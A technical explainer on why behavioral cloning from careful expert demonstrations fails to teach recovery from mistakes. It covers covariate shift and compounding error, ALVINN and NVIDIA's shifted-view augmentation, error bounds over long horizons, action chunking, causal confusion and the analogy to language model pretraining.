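# Why imitating careful experts does not teach a model to recover from its own mistakes

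## Why does a careful expert's record leave out recovery?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of someone who already does it well. Engineers use it for cars, robot arms and, in a form described below, language models. Its appeal is that nobody has to write rules for the task or a formula that scores success. Its best-known weakness is that a program can match its teacher closely on the recordings and still fail when it acts alone, because its first mistakes take it into situations that the teacher never got into and so never recorded.

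The standard example is a network that learns to steer a car. A good driver drives along a road while a camera films the view ahead and a computer logs the steering angle. The car's *state* at each moment is its position in the lane, its heading, and the shape of the road ahead. The camera image is the network's evidence about that state, and the steering angle is the *action*. A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The sequence of states and actions in one drive is a *trajectory*, and the number of steps in it is the *horizon*. At ten frames a second, a ten-minute drive has a horizon of 6,000 steps.

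*Behavioral cloning* is the simplest way to use such a recording. It cuts the trajectories into separate pairs of image and steering angle, then fits a policy π to them by ordinary supervised learning:

training error of π = average of ℓ(π(s), a) over the pairs (s, a) in the expert's record

Here ℓ is a measure of disagreement, such as the squared difference between the network's steering angle and the driver's. The training loss compares the policy with the expert only at states the expert visited, as the slides of the University of Washington's *Imitation Learning* lecture point out. On the road, the disagreement that matters is the average over states the network itself reaches, which is an average over a different set of images. A gap between the inputs a model trained on and those it receives in use is called *covariate shift*, and in imitation the model's own actions cause it. *A Survey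 of End-to-End Driving* (2020) calls this distribution shift, because the car's own driving leads it to states unseen in training.

### Three conditions that combine

A careful driver's recording covers only a narrow range of positions. Suppose the driver never strays more than 20 centimetres from the centre of the lane. One policy steers back toward the centre from any position. Another does the same inside the 20-centimetre band but holds the wheel straight outside it, so it can't recover once the car leaves the band. Both have zero training error on the recording, so which one the engineers get depends on the network's design, its starting weights and luck. A position near the road's edge is an *off-distribution state*, one that the demonstrations contain rarely or never.

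That gap does harm because the network's actions affect its next inputs and can take the car near the edge. An image classifier, by contrast, gets the same next photograph whether or not it mistakes a cat for a dog. At 20 metres per second, a one-degree heading error moves the car about 35 centimetres sideways every second, so the next image comes from a part of the lane where the network has fewer examples, or none. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong too. This growth in errors is called *compounding error*, and its speed depends on the task.

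The training signal also doesn't distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones. Suppose two networks each miss the driver's steering angle by one degree on every recorded frame. One errs alternately left and right and weaves slightly, while the other always errs to the right and pulls steadily toward the verge. Their mean squared errors are identical. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) contrasts imitation learning with reinforcement learning, where the learner receives rewards for good behavior and penalties for bad. A clone is trained only on its discrepancy from the demonstrations, so an error on a wide, empty straight counts the same as an equal error on a bridge.

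Removing any one of the three conditions would make the problem much less severe. If the network had examples from the edge, it could learn to steer back. If its errors did not affect its inputs, they would stay isolated. If the training signal weighted errors by their consequences, it would focus training on the mistakes that put the car in the ditch, though the network would still have to learn what to do once it was there.

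More recordings of the same kind may not help. *RaC* (2025), a study of robots on long tasks, argues that collecting more full expert demonstrations mostly adds good trajectories and leaves failure states thinly covered. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) similarly argues that even agents with flexible models and large datasets sometimes make errors, which take them outside the recorded data.

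Some of a clone's failures can come from too little training on what the record already holds, rather than from gaps in it. More training can reduce these failures, so the robot needs to recover less often. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated household robot trained on 20,000 demonstrations, about 1,950 hours of people operating the robot by remote control. Half of the 100 tasks came from the 2025 contest, with the same demonstrations as before, yet the team's score on those 50 tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371, where 1 is complete success. The main change was a longer training run, though the team also made several adjustments to the model.

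### Careful driving narrows the record

One might expect a better driver to make a better teacher in every respect. A small calculation shows why this can fail. Let x be the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and suppose that each second the driver removes a fraction k of it while bumps and wind add a random push with standard deviation σ:

x(next second) = (1 − k) · x(now) + random push

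Over a long drive the distances settle into a spread of σ / √(1 − (1 − k)²). If σ is 10 centimetres and the pushes are normally distributed, a relaxed driver who removes a tenth of the error each second has a spread of about 23 centimetres, and an attentive one who removes half of it has a spread of less than 12. The attentive driver's spread is roughly half as large, but large errors are far rarer. The relaxed driver is more than 50 centimetres out for about one second in 34, and the attentive driver for about one in 67,000, or once in some 19 hours of driving.

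Both drivers know what to do at 50 centimetres, and the attentive one would do it better. But a recording includes a correction only if the car drifted far enough to need one, and part of a driver's skill is preventing that drift. The attentive driver's recording therefore covers fewer positions on the road, though it is more accurate for those it covers. Which recording makes the better clone depends on how far the clone will stray, which nobody knows before training it. Engineers can also widen the record on purpose, by disturbing the expert or by adding examples that the expert never produced. The oldest well-documented system of this kind used added examples.

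### ALVINN and the shifted road

ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University from the late 1980s. Dean Pomerleau described the first version in *ALVINN* in 1988. He trained it on 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes, each with a known correct turn, rather than on a human driver's steering. The network then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. The program that drew the scenes varied the position and angle of the road, so the data included off-centre views without anyone having to plan for recovery. As a next step, Pomerleau was considering training the network on real images while a person drove. He warned in the paper that such a network must see how to return to the road centre after a mistake, as well as how to drive accurately.

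By 1990 Pomerleau had switched from training on drawn road scenes to training on live driving. Drawing the scenes took about six hours of computing, and more complicated roads would have needed a far more complicated drawing program. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes his new method, in which a person drove the van while the network trained on the live camera image and the person's current steering direction. One problem was that the driver kept to the middle of the road, so the network would never get examples of correcting a misalignment. Another was that a long straight stretch produced so many near-identical images that the network lost what it had learned about curves.

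Pomerleau considered having the driver swerve so that the recording would include recoveries, but decided against it. A network trained on the whole recording would learn to swerve off the road as well as back onto it. To prevent this, someone would have had to turn learning off each time the driver swerved away and on again for the return. Swerving in traffic is also dangerous.

He used software to generate the missing views. From each camera image, it produced 14 more, showing how the road would look if the van were up to 1.25 metres to either side and pointed up to six degrees away from its true heading. The camera's position above the ground was known, so the software could calculate these views using perspective geometry.

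A shifted image with the driver's original steering angle would have been worse than useless, because it would have taught the network to drive straight on while off-centre. Each copy needed a new label. Pomerleau assumed that the driver was heading for a point a fixed distance ahead, and that the right action from any shifted position was the arc leading to that same point. If the point lies l metres ahead of the shifted van and d metres to one side, the arc has radius

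r = (l² + d²) / 2d

If the van is half a metre off centre on a straight road and the point is 20 metres ahead, the formula gives a gentle curve back toward the centre, with a radius of about 400 metres. The formula supplied this correction, which the human driver had never made during the recording.

Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes a variant that used seven shifts to each side in steps of 25 centimetres. After training for about five minutes while a person drove at four miles per hour, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road that were not in the training data. Pomerleau's *Knowledge-based Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Robot Driving* (1993) reports speeds of up to 55 miles per hour.

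It is unclear how much of this success came from the recovery examples themselves. Pomerleau compared three networks on a 100-metre stretch of bicycle path. The one trained only on raw camera images soon drove off the right-hand side, while the one also trained on shifted images completed the course. But the training stretch had ended in a long right turn, and he attributed the first network's failure to overlearning that turn. The shifted images added both variety and examples of recovery, so the test does not show how much each helped. A third network, which also kept a store of older images, held the van's position to a standard deviation of about 15 centimetres, compared with 63 for the second.

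A camera moved a metre to the right would capture ground missing from the original image, so the manufactured views had to fill in that strip. The first method for doing this smeared the road markings sideways. The length of the smear happened to match the correct steering angle, so the network learned to steer by the smear, which was absent when the network drove for itself. A more realistic fill cut steering error on test images by 37 percent.

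A quarter of a century later, the chip maker NVIDIA used the same remedy on public roads. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) states that data from the human driver alone are not sufficient, because the network must learn to recover from mistakes. NVIDIA's engineers mounted three cameras behind the windshield. The left and right cameras recorded what the centre camera would have seen if the car had been off to one side, and software generated the views from other positions. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a history of the project, explains that these images were labelled with steering commands that would guide the car back to the middle of the lane. The software treated the ground as flat, which distorted cars, poles and trees, but the engineers found that this mattered little in training.

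In both projects the corrections came from the engineers' knowledge of cameras and steering, which made the remedy easy to apply. Engineers have comparable knowledge for few other tasks.

### A language model as a clone

A language model fits the same description with little adjustment. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. The policy is the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. A finished text is a trajectory with one step per token. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text, which is behavioral cloning with human writers as the experts. The training error at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the writer used.

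All three conditions have counterparts in language models. A published proof rarely contains a false step followed by its retraction, because the author removed the false step before publishing. During pretraining, the model always predicts the next token from human text, but in use its own tokens become part of the input for everything that follows. The training error also doesn't account for consequences, so a wrong digit in line two of a calculation adds no more to it than an unexpected synonym to which the model had given the same probability. There is also no evident equivalent for text of Pomerleau's formula, which could calculate the right steering for a vehicle displaced by half a metre.

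The comparison with driving is limited because tokens are discrete. A steering angle is almost always off by some small amount, so a driving clone is always drifting a little. A language model that picks the token an expert would have picked has made no error, and it can go on that way for long stretches. When it does make an error, the error may be large, since leaving out a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

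The other difference is that text has many authors, some more careful than others. Web pages include wrong answers, arguments, and forum threads in which a competent person corrects a beginner. The record therefore includes some of the states that a single expert's record would leave out, but it also gives a model the beginners' mistakes to imitate.

In *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data*, Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026) studied a small version of this situation. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on written-out routes across a 20-by-20 grid where entering some cells carried a penalty. Some models saw only an expert's routes, which never began in a penalty cell. Others saw the routes of a novice who ignored the penalties, with the expert taking over after two consecutive moves in penalty cells. When started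 inside a penalty cell, the expert-trained models failed to produce valid routes to the goal. The models that had seen corrections often produced a valid route, and sometimes the best one, although no training example had started in such a cell.

Training on corrections also taught models to repeat the novice's mistakes. When the start was safe but the novice's direct route ran through costly cells, the expert-trained models generally avoided those cells, while those trained on corrections entered them, as the novice had. It helped to label the routes. Yu and colleagues marked which parts of each route came from the novice and which from the expert, and asked for an expert route at test time. Even when only 0.5 percent of the training routes were the expert's alone, these models found the best path around the costly cells in 30 percent of cases on average, while models trained without the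 marks almost never did. But when every training route was marked, the models failed entirely if the test prompt left out the mark. The grid also provided corrections more reliably than the web does, since a novice who stayed in costly cells for two moves always met an expert, whereas a forum thread may end with the mistake uncorrected.

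## How fast do small errors grow over a long task?

Engineers usually measure a clone's error per step. For example, a steering network might disagree with the driver on one frame in a thousand. But on the road, the total error over a whole drive is what matters. Estimating that total from the per-step error requires an assumption about what the clone does after its first mistake. Depending on the assumption, the total can grow with the square of the task's length, exponentially, or not at all.

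### The quadratic bound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved the result that much of the later theory starts from. Suppose a task lasts H steps, and each step carries a penalty between 0 (good) and 1 (bad). Let ε be the chance that the clone picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. Then the clone's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most εH².

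To see why, start the clone and the expert in the same state and expose them to the same bumps and gusts. As long as the clone has matched every action, it is in the same state as the expert. Its first mistake therefore always happens in a state the expert also reached, which is where the training error applies. Let ε_t be the chance of disagreement at step t in the expert's states. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is then at most ε_t. Up to that point the clone has paid exactly what the expert paid. After it, the training error gives no information about the clone, so the proof assumes the worst: from step t on, each of the H − t + 1 steps costs 1 more than the expert's. Adding up the possibilities for t from 1 to H gives

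extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t · (H − t + 1) ≤ H · Σ ε_t = εH²

The last step holds because ε is the average of the ε_t. If the error is the same at every step, the middle expression is εH(H + 1)/2, which is about half the final bound. The extra cost also cannot exceed H, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as min{H, εH²}.

One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can spoil. To guarantee less than one extra bad frame on average over the ten-minute drive of 6,000 frames, the network's error rate would have to be below one in 36 million. If the cost grew only in proportion to H, an error rate below one in 6,000 would be enough.

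### A road and a ditch

The proof assumes that a clone never gets back on course. A task with two states, a road and a ditch, shows that this can happen. On the road, holding the wheel keeps the car there and reversing puts it in the ditch. In the ditch, reversing gets the car out in one step and holding leaves it stuck. Each step that ends in the ditch adds a penalty of 1. The expert holds the wheel on the road and would reverse in the ditch, but it never enters the ditch, so the demonstrations show only holding.

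A clone trained on them learns to hold on the road, with a small chance ε of reversing by mistake at each step. It has no examples from the ditch, so the natural guess is to hold there too. If it does, it stays in the ditch, and the probability that it is there after t steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^t. With ε = 0.01, it spends an average of about 37 out of 100 steps in the ditch. When ε is much smaller than 1/H, the average over H steps is close to εH²/2, so no general bound could improve on Ross and Bagnell's by more than a factor of about two.

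Now suppose the clone sometimes reverses out of the ditch, with probability r on each step it starts there. Its error on the expert's data is still 0.01, whatever r is.

| Chance of recovery per step (r) | Steps in the ditch, out of 100 | Steps in the ditch, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 114 |
| 0.02 | 23 | 56 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.9 |

Doubling the length of the task doubles the damage with a recovery chance of 0.5 and roughly triples it with no recovery. With a smaller ε, the increase without recovery would be closer to fourfold, but here 63 percent of those runs have already failed by step 100 and can't fail again. Even a recovery chance of 0.1 avoids more than three quarters of the damage. On a long drive, the share of time in the ditch settles at ε/(ε + r). For a clone that rarely errs, doubling r therefore helps about as much as halving ε, but the demonstrations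 contain information only about ε.

### Recoverability

Whether recovery is possible at all depends on the task, and theorists have a measure for this. Let Q(s, a) be the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then letting the expert act for the rest of the task. The task has *recoverability* constant μ if, at every step, for every state s and action a,

Q(s, a) − Q(s, expert's action) ≤ μ

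So μ is the most harm a single wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When μ is small, the expert can recover from any single mistake with little harm done. In the ditch example μ is 1, because the wrong action leads to one step in the ditch and the expert reverses out on the next. If the ditch were a cliff, μ would be as large as H.

A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, connects μ to the total. A learner's extra cost equals the sum, over the steps of its own run, of the expected gap between Q for its action and Q for the expert's. Each gap is at most μ and is zero when the two agree, so

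extra cost ≤ μ · (expected number of disagreements in the states the learner reaches)

If the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate of at most ε in the states it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most μεH, which grows linearly with the horizon H when μ is a constant. The DAgger algorithm aims for this bound by having the expert label states that the learner reached.

Behavioral cloning keeps disagreement with the expert low only in the states the expert visits, so it can do badly even on a task where mistakes are easy to recover from. In the ditch example, recovery is as easy as it can be in a task that penalizes mistakes at all, yet the total penalty for a clone that never recovers still grows quadratically with the length of the task. In the cliff example, the expert's advice is useless after a fall, so the only protection is to fall less often.

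### When the horizon drops out of the bound

In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra proved a result that seems to contradict all this. For cloning with logarithmic loss, the loss that language models minimize in pretraining, they found a guarantee that does not depend on the horizon. Its two main conditions are that the total reward for a run stays within a fixed range, say from 0 to 1, regardless of the number of steps, and that the *policy class*, the set of policies from which the learner chooses, contains the expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates the result for models that generate text.

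The proof treats each trajectory as a single data point. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for the states that follow. The environment's part is the same for every policy. So the policy with the lowest total logarithmic loss is also the one that gives the recorded trajectories the highest probability, and statisticians have long known how well such a maximum-likelihood choice performs. They measure the gap between two distributions P and Q by the squared *Hellinger distance*,

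D² = Σ (√P(o) − √Q(o))², summed over all possible trajectories o

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. If the class Π contains |Π| policies, one of them the expert, and there are n demonstrations, then with probability at least 1 − δ the clone's distribution over trajectories satisfies

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π| / δ) / n

The horizon does not appear, because n counts whole trajectories.

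The square of this distance bounds how much reward the clone loses relative to an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. Let w be the probability that the clone takes all the expert's actions along one of the expert's trajectories. The chance that the clone never departs from the expert's choices during a run is the average of w over the expert's trajectories, and the definition above gives D² = 2 − 2 · average(√w). Since 1 − w = (1 − √w)(1 + √w) ≤ 2(1 − √w), the chance of any departure is at most D². A departure loses at most the whole reward of 1, so the clone's expected shortfall is also at most D².

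With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.034, so the clone departs from the expert's choices in at most about 3.4 percent of runs, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. The general guarantee is weaker for an expert who acts partly at random, because the shortfall can be as large as D, which is about 0.18 here, instead of D².

Both theorems are correct. Ross and Bagnell treat the error per step as fixed while the task gets longer, but longer demonstrations also contain more labelled actions. If a clone makes one mistake in 3.4 percent of its runs, and each run has H steps, its error per step is about 0.034/H, which shrinks as H grows. Putting this into εH² gives 0.034 · H. Because the whole run is now worth 1 instead of H, we divide by H and get 0.034 again.

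The quadratic growth returns if every step can earn a reward of 1 and the expert may follow a different rule at each step, because the maximum total reward and the logarithm of the number of candidate policies then both grow with H. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* covers such tasks when the number of states is limited. With |S| states and N demonstrations, cloning's error rate is around |S|/N, which makes the bound |S|H²/N. The paper also constructs a task in which a learner cannot avoid compounding errors once it reaches states missing from the demonstrations. A network that applies the same weights at every step has fewer ways to differ from step to step, so the horizon-free guarantee fits it better.

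The horizon-free argument covers only the time before the clone first leaves the expert's path. It limits how often the clone leaves but not what it does afterwards, so the 34 failed runs in 1,000 may all be complete failures. In the table above, the clone that never gets out of the ditch and the one that gets out half the time give every expert trajectory exactly the same probability. They therefore have the same logarithmic loss and the same Hellinger distance from the expert, and the theorem gives them the same guarantee. More demonstrations from the same expert would make both leave the road less often, but would not favor the one that can return.

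### When the class does not contain the expert

Often, none of the policies a learner can represent matches the expert, a problem Rohatgi and colleagues call *misspecification*. A human driver may remember a pedestrian who has just walked behind a parked van, while the network receives only the current frame. Rohatgi and colleagues give the examples of a language model too small to represent the distribution of all text on the internet and a weak student model trained to imitate a powerful teacher. They compare the clone with the best policy the learner can represent, measuring each one's squared Hellinger distance from the expert. When the clone is trained with logarithmic loss, the ratio of its distance to the best policy's can grow in proportion to the number of steps in the task.

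A class of two policies shows how this can happen. Suppose a task begins with one of many possible prompts and then takes 1,000 actions. Policy A copies the expert perfectly on 99 percent of prompts, but on the other 1 percent it gives each of the expert's actions a probability of only 0.01. Policy B gives the expert's action a probability of 0.961 at every step, on every prompt. A's logarithmic loss on a bad prompt is 1,000 · log(100), or about 4,600, which averages to about 46 per run over all prompts. B's loss is about 40 on every run. Training therefore selects B, even though B has almost no chance of completing 1,000 steps without departing from the expert, and A does so on 99 percent of prompts.

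If the task had only 10 actions, training would still pick B, but B would complete about two thirds of its runs without a departure, whereas it fails on all runs of the longer task. The better policy fails on 1 percent of runs at either length.

In the worst case the ratio has no limit. If an otherwise excellent policy gives zero probability to a single action in the record, its logarithmic loss is infinite, so training won't select it. Rohatgi and colleagues show that mixing a little of the expert's own probabilities into the loss removes this problem, provided the learner has access to them, as it may when the expert is another model. But they prove that no method that minimizes a sum of separate losses for each step can eliminate the growth with H. In the task their proof uses, the best available policy is almost perfect, with a squared distance of 2^−H from the expert. The theorem therefore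 rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that practical models get worse in proportion to their output length.

The demonstrations contain the information needed to do better. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator compares candidate policies in pairs on whole trajectories, and caps how much any one trajectory can count. It would reject B in the example, because A gives a higher probability to 99 percent of the trajectories. With this method, the ratio stays below a constant at any horizon. But the method requires a lot of computation, because it has to search for each candidate's strongest rival. For a simple family of text models, Rohatgi and colleagues prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can hold the ratio constant as the horizon grows. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, an efficient algorithm can reduce the ratio to H/K for any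 fixed K, though the computation required rises with K.

Even the best policy in the class will make mistakes that the expert would not, and a learner that only watches the expert can't know which of them matter. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) therefore argues for letting the learner act. A robot with different senses or limbs from its human teacher must err somewhere, and it needs to interact with its environment to discover which errors compound and do serious harm. The road-and-bridge problem from the previous section is worse here, because the loss treats all mistakes alike and the clone can't avoid making some. It should make them on the wide, empty stretch of road rather than on the bridge.

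### Steering angles and exponential growth

The bounds so far count a step as wrong if the clone's action differs at all from the expert's. This makes sense for tokens, but a clone's steering angle almost never equals the driver's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the example of a learner that sees n exact samples of an unknown curve of limited steepness. It can learn to predict the rest of the curve to within about 1/n, but its chance of getting a new point exactly right is zero, so ε is 1 and the quadratic bound guarantees nothing. One could round the angles to a finite set of values, but the rounding errors might also grow over the task.

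For continuous actions, error growth depends on how each step changes a small offset. If each step multiplies the offset by 0.9, it fades, and even if every step adds a new error of the same size, the total is at most ten times a single error. If each step multiplies the offset by 1.05, it becomes 131 times as large in 100 steps and about 17,000 times as large in 200.

Growth of this kind is no surprise in a task like balancing a pole, where the pole falls if nobody acts. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that it can also occur in systems that settle down by themselves. Their definition of stability is strict. Take any two starting states and any two sequences of actions. For some constant C and some ρ below 1, the resulting trajectories must satisfy

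gap after t steps ≤ C · ρᵗ · (initial gap) + C · Σ ρ^(t−k) · (gap between the actions at step k)

so that the effect of every disturbance dies away exponentially. They require this both of the system on its own and of the system with the expert in control. Even so, they constructed a family of tasks in which a learner can bring its error on the expert's states down to a small value ε_n with n demonstrations, while its cost in use is at least a constant times 1.05^H · ε_n, up to a fixed ceiling.

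The construction uses two versions of a task, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which one it is in. Two coordinates of the state matter here. The demonstrations show how the expert reacts to offsets in the second coordinate, but not in the first. Let a be the clone's reaction to an offset in the first coordinate. With one choice of the constants, each step multiplies such an offset by 1.5 + a in one version of the task and by a − 0.875 in the other. To shrink the offset, a must lie between −2.5 and −0.5 in the first version and between −0.125 and 1.875 in the second. No value works for both, and the best compromise still lets offsets grow by almost 19 percent per step. At that rate, an offset of one thousandth reaches 1 in about 40 steps. The initial offset comes from a separate part of the task, where the clone has to learn a curve from samples and gets it slightly wrong.

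This can happen even in a stable system, where a clone that did nothing would be safe in both versions. The expert's reaction to the second coordinate cancels a link between the two coordinates, and in one version that link is what stops the first coordinate from growing. The expert makes up for the loss with a strong correction in the first coordinate. The clone learns the cancellation from the demonstrations, but they don't include the correction, so it does worse than if it had copied nothing.

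The theorem is a worst-case result with several assumptions. The learner does not know the equations of the system and cannot experiment with it. Its policy must also be simple: the action depends only on the current state and changes smoothly with it, and any randomness in the action is the same in every state. Under these restrictions, the result holds for any training method, including behavioral cloning and forms of reinforcement learning that use only recorded data, even if the learner knows the cost function. For systems that are unstable without the expert, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger theorem, in which the cost grows like 2^H and no kind of policy helps, as long as the state has enough dimensions.

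Policies that break one of the three restrictions can avoid this error growth in the stable case. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which each step multiplies the offset by either +ρ or −ρ, with ρ above 1, and then adds the clone's action. The clone doesn't know the sign, so a smooth rule that reacts in proportion to the offset will fail for one of the two signs. But a clone can alternate, subtracting ρ times the offset on one step and adding ρ times the offset on the next. One of these two actions will bring the offset to zero, whichever sign applies. Choosing between them by coin toss also works most of the time, because each toss has an even chance of removing the offset, but a wrong choice makes the offset grow by a factor of 2ρ. A clone with a memory can do better by working out the sign from what happened after its last action.

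Ordinary cloning with a smooth policy also avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are spread widely enough, even when the system would be unstable without the expert. Specifically, the states at each step after the first must have a smooth probability density over a region, with little probability near its boundary, and the clone's training error must be small to begin with. The cost in use is then at most the training error times a factor that grows in proportion to H, plus a small term for the states near the boundary. Random disturbances can produce such a spread if they can push the system in every direction. The attentive driver of the previous section, who almost never strays from the centre of the lane, provides much less spread than the relaxed one.

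Simchowitz and colleagues also ran several kinds of clone on their constructed stable system. A plain network trained with squared error performed worse in use as training went on, even as its error on held-out expert data fell. Over long runs, purely random actions did better than any policy that chose one action at a time, because the system's stability kept the effects of the random actions from accumulating. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually refining random noise, did better than the plain network. They improved further when they executed several actions at a time, and their error then no longer grew exponentially. These tests confirm the mechanism on a system that the researchers designed to expose it, but they don't measure how often a real robot arm or car has such dynamics.

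### Executing several actions before looking again

Many robot-learning systems use *action chunking*, in which the policy observes the state once, predicts a sequence of actions, and executes some or all of them before observing the state again. This can help a policy trained by imitation, although control engineers usually warn against acting without feedback because the robot can't react to anything that happens in the meantime. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why it can help in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*.

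In the constructed system above, the damage comes from the clone's reactions. The clone reacts wrongly to a small offset because it has no example of one, which makes the offset larger, and at the next step it reacts to the larger offset. If it instead commits to a sequence of actions, it doesn't react again until the sequence ends, and a stable system shrinks the offset in the meantime. Suppose that a wrong reaction can multiply an offset by up to 5 and that the system then removes a tenth of it per step. After 16 steps, 0.9^16 or about 0.19 of the enlarged offset remains, which is less than the offset before the clone reacted. If the reaction could multiply the offset by 50, the sequence would need to be only 38 steps long, because the necessary length grows with the logarithm of the multiplier.

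Zhang and colleagues prove that if the system is stable without control and the chunks are long enough, the clone's total squared deviation from the expert's trajectory is at most a constant times its error on the expert's data. The constant does not depend on the length of the task. Each chunk must also be the sequence that some stable policy would produce in a simulated system. This simulated system need not resemble the real one closely, so the clone doesn't have to learn accurate dynamics. But the clone must execute each chunk before predicting the next. A policy that predicts 16 actions, executes one and then predicts again still reacts at every step, so it gets no protection.

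Zhang and colleagues tested this on *tool hang*, a difficult task from the robomimic robot-learning benchmarks in which a simulated arm assembles a small stand and hangs a tool on it. They trained a capable policy, then trained a set of clones to imitate 100 of its runs. The clones differed in design only in how many actions they predicted at a time. The researchers also varied how many of those actions each clone executed before receiving a new observation. Executing slightly more actions between observations raised the success rate drastically, while the number predicted had a smaller and less lasting effect.

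The set-up also rules out some other explanations for why chunking helped. Engineers often say that chunking helps when the camera misses part of the scene, or when human demonstrators pause or solve the task in different ways. Neither applied here, because the clones received the full state of the simulation and the expert was a deterministic policy that depended only on that state. Chunking may still have those other benefits in practice.

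Chunking leaves recovery to the physical system instead of teaching it to the clone, so it works only if that system is stable. Robot arms often are, because the policy only chooses positions for the hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the hand there and holds it against disturbances. When Zhang and colleagues tried chunking on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller, it performed very badly. For unstable systems, the 2^H theorem rules out any remedy that changes only the policy or the training method, so the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding random disturbances to some of the expert's runs is enough to keep errors from growing exponentially if the system and the policies are smooth and the expert can steady the system.

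## Why can a clone that predicts the expert better perform worse?

The bounds above give a better guarantee whenever the clone's error on the expert's data is lower. Yet engineers have repeatedly found that giving a clone an extra input made it predict the expert more accurately but perform worse when it acted alone. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known explanation.

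### A light on the dashboard

Suppose two networks of the same design learn to drive from the same recording. One receives the whole camera image, including the dashboard, and the other receives it with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both networks reach a low training error, but only the one with the masked image drives well. The network with the full image has learned to brake when the light is on, so it does not start braking for a pedestrian, because the light is still off. If it does brake, the light comes on and makes it keep braking.

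This is *causal confusion*: the clone relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. In the account that de Haan and colleagues give, the confusion arises because the recent past affects everything in the picture:

previous state and action → pedestrian in view → driver brakes

previous state and action → brake light on

If a pedestrian was in the road a tenth of a second ago, they are probably still there, so the driver is still braking. The driver's earlier braking also turned on the brake light. The light and braking therefore occur together in the recording, even though the light doesn't affect the driver's decision to brake.

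Suppose the driver brakes on 5 percent of frames, always for 30 frames at a time, and the light turns on and off one frame after the braking starts and stops. When the light is on, the driver is braking on 29 out of 30 frames, or 97 percent. If a mechanic rewires the light to come on at random, the driver ignores it and still brakes on 5 percent of frames, whether the light is on or off. Causal theorists write the 97 percent as p(brake | light on) and the 5 percent as p(brake | do(light on)), where "do" means that someone has set the variable from outside.

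A test on held-out recordings measures only how well a clone has learned the first kind of relationship. But when the clone drives, its own actions switch the light on and off. A mistaken touch of the brake turns the light on when there is no pedestrian, as the mechanic's wiring does. So the clone must predict what the expert would do if the light had come on for some unrelated reason. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine prove, under mild assumptions, that a model can make such predictions correctly for every variable only if it has the right causal graph.

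### More information, worse results

To test this, they added the expert's previous action to the inputs of several standard tasks. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward, they added it to the list of numbers describing the state. In three Atari games, Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. A second set of clones, with the same network design and demonstrations, received random noise in place of the previous action in MountainCar and Hopper, and the unaltered screen in the Atari games.

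Clones that saw the previous action and clones that didn't both reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. The rewards of the clones that didn't see it approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while the clones that saw it either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. In Pong, the clones that saw the previous action had a lower loss on held-out data but earned less reward when they played.

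The experimenters planted the misleading cue in these tasks, so the results show that the failure can happen but not how often it does. For evidence from a more natural setting, they turned to *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). Wang's team trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using 2.5 million frames of driving by the game's own navigation system, which served as the expert. The networks received the view through the windshield and an overhead map of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions, the map also showed where the car itself had recently been. The team drew some maps with the car's direction of travel at the top and others with north at the top.

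| Overhead map | Loss on held-out data | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel up, no history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Direction of travel up, with history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North up, no history | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North up, with history | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

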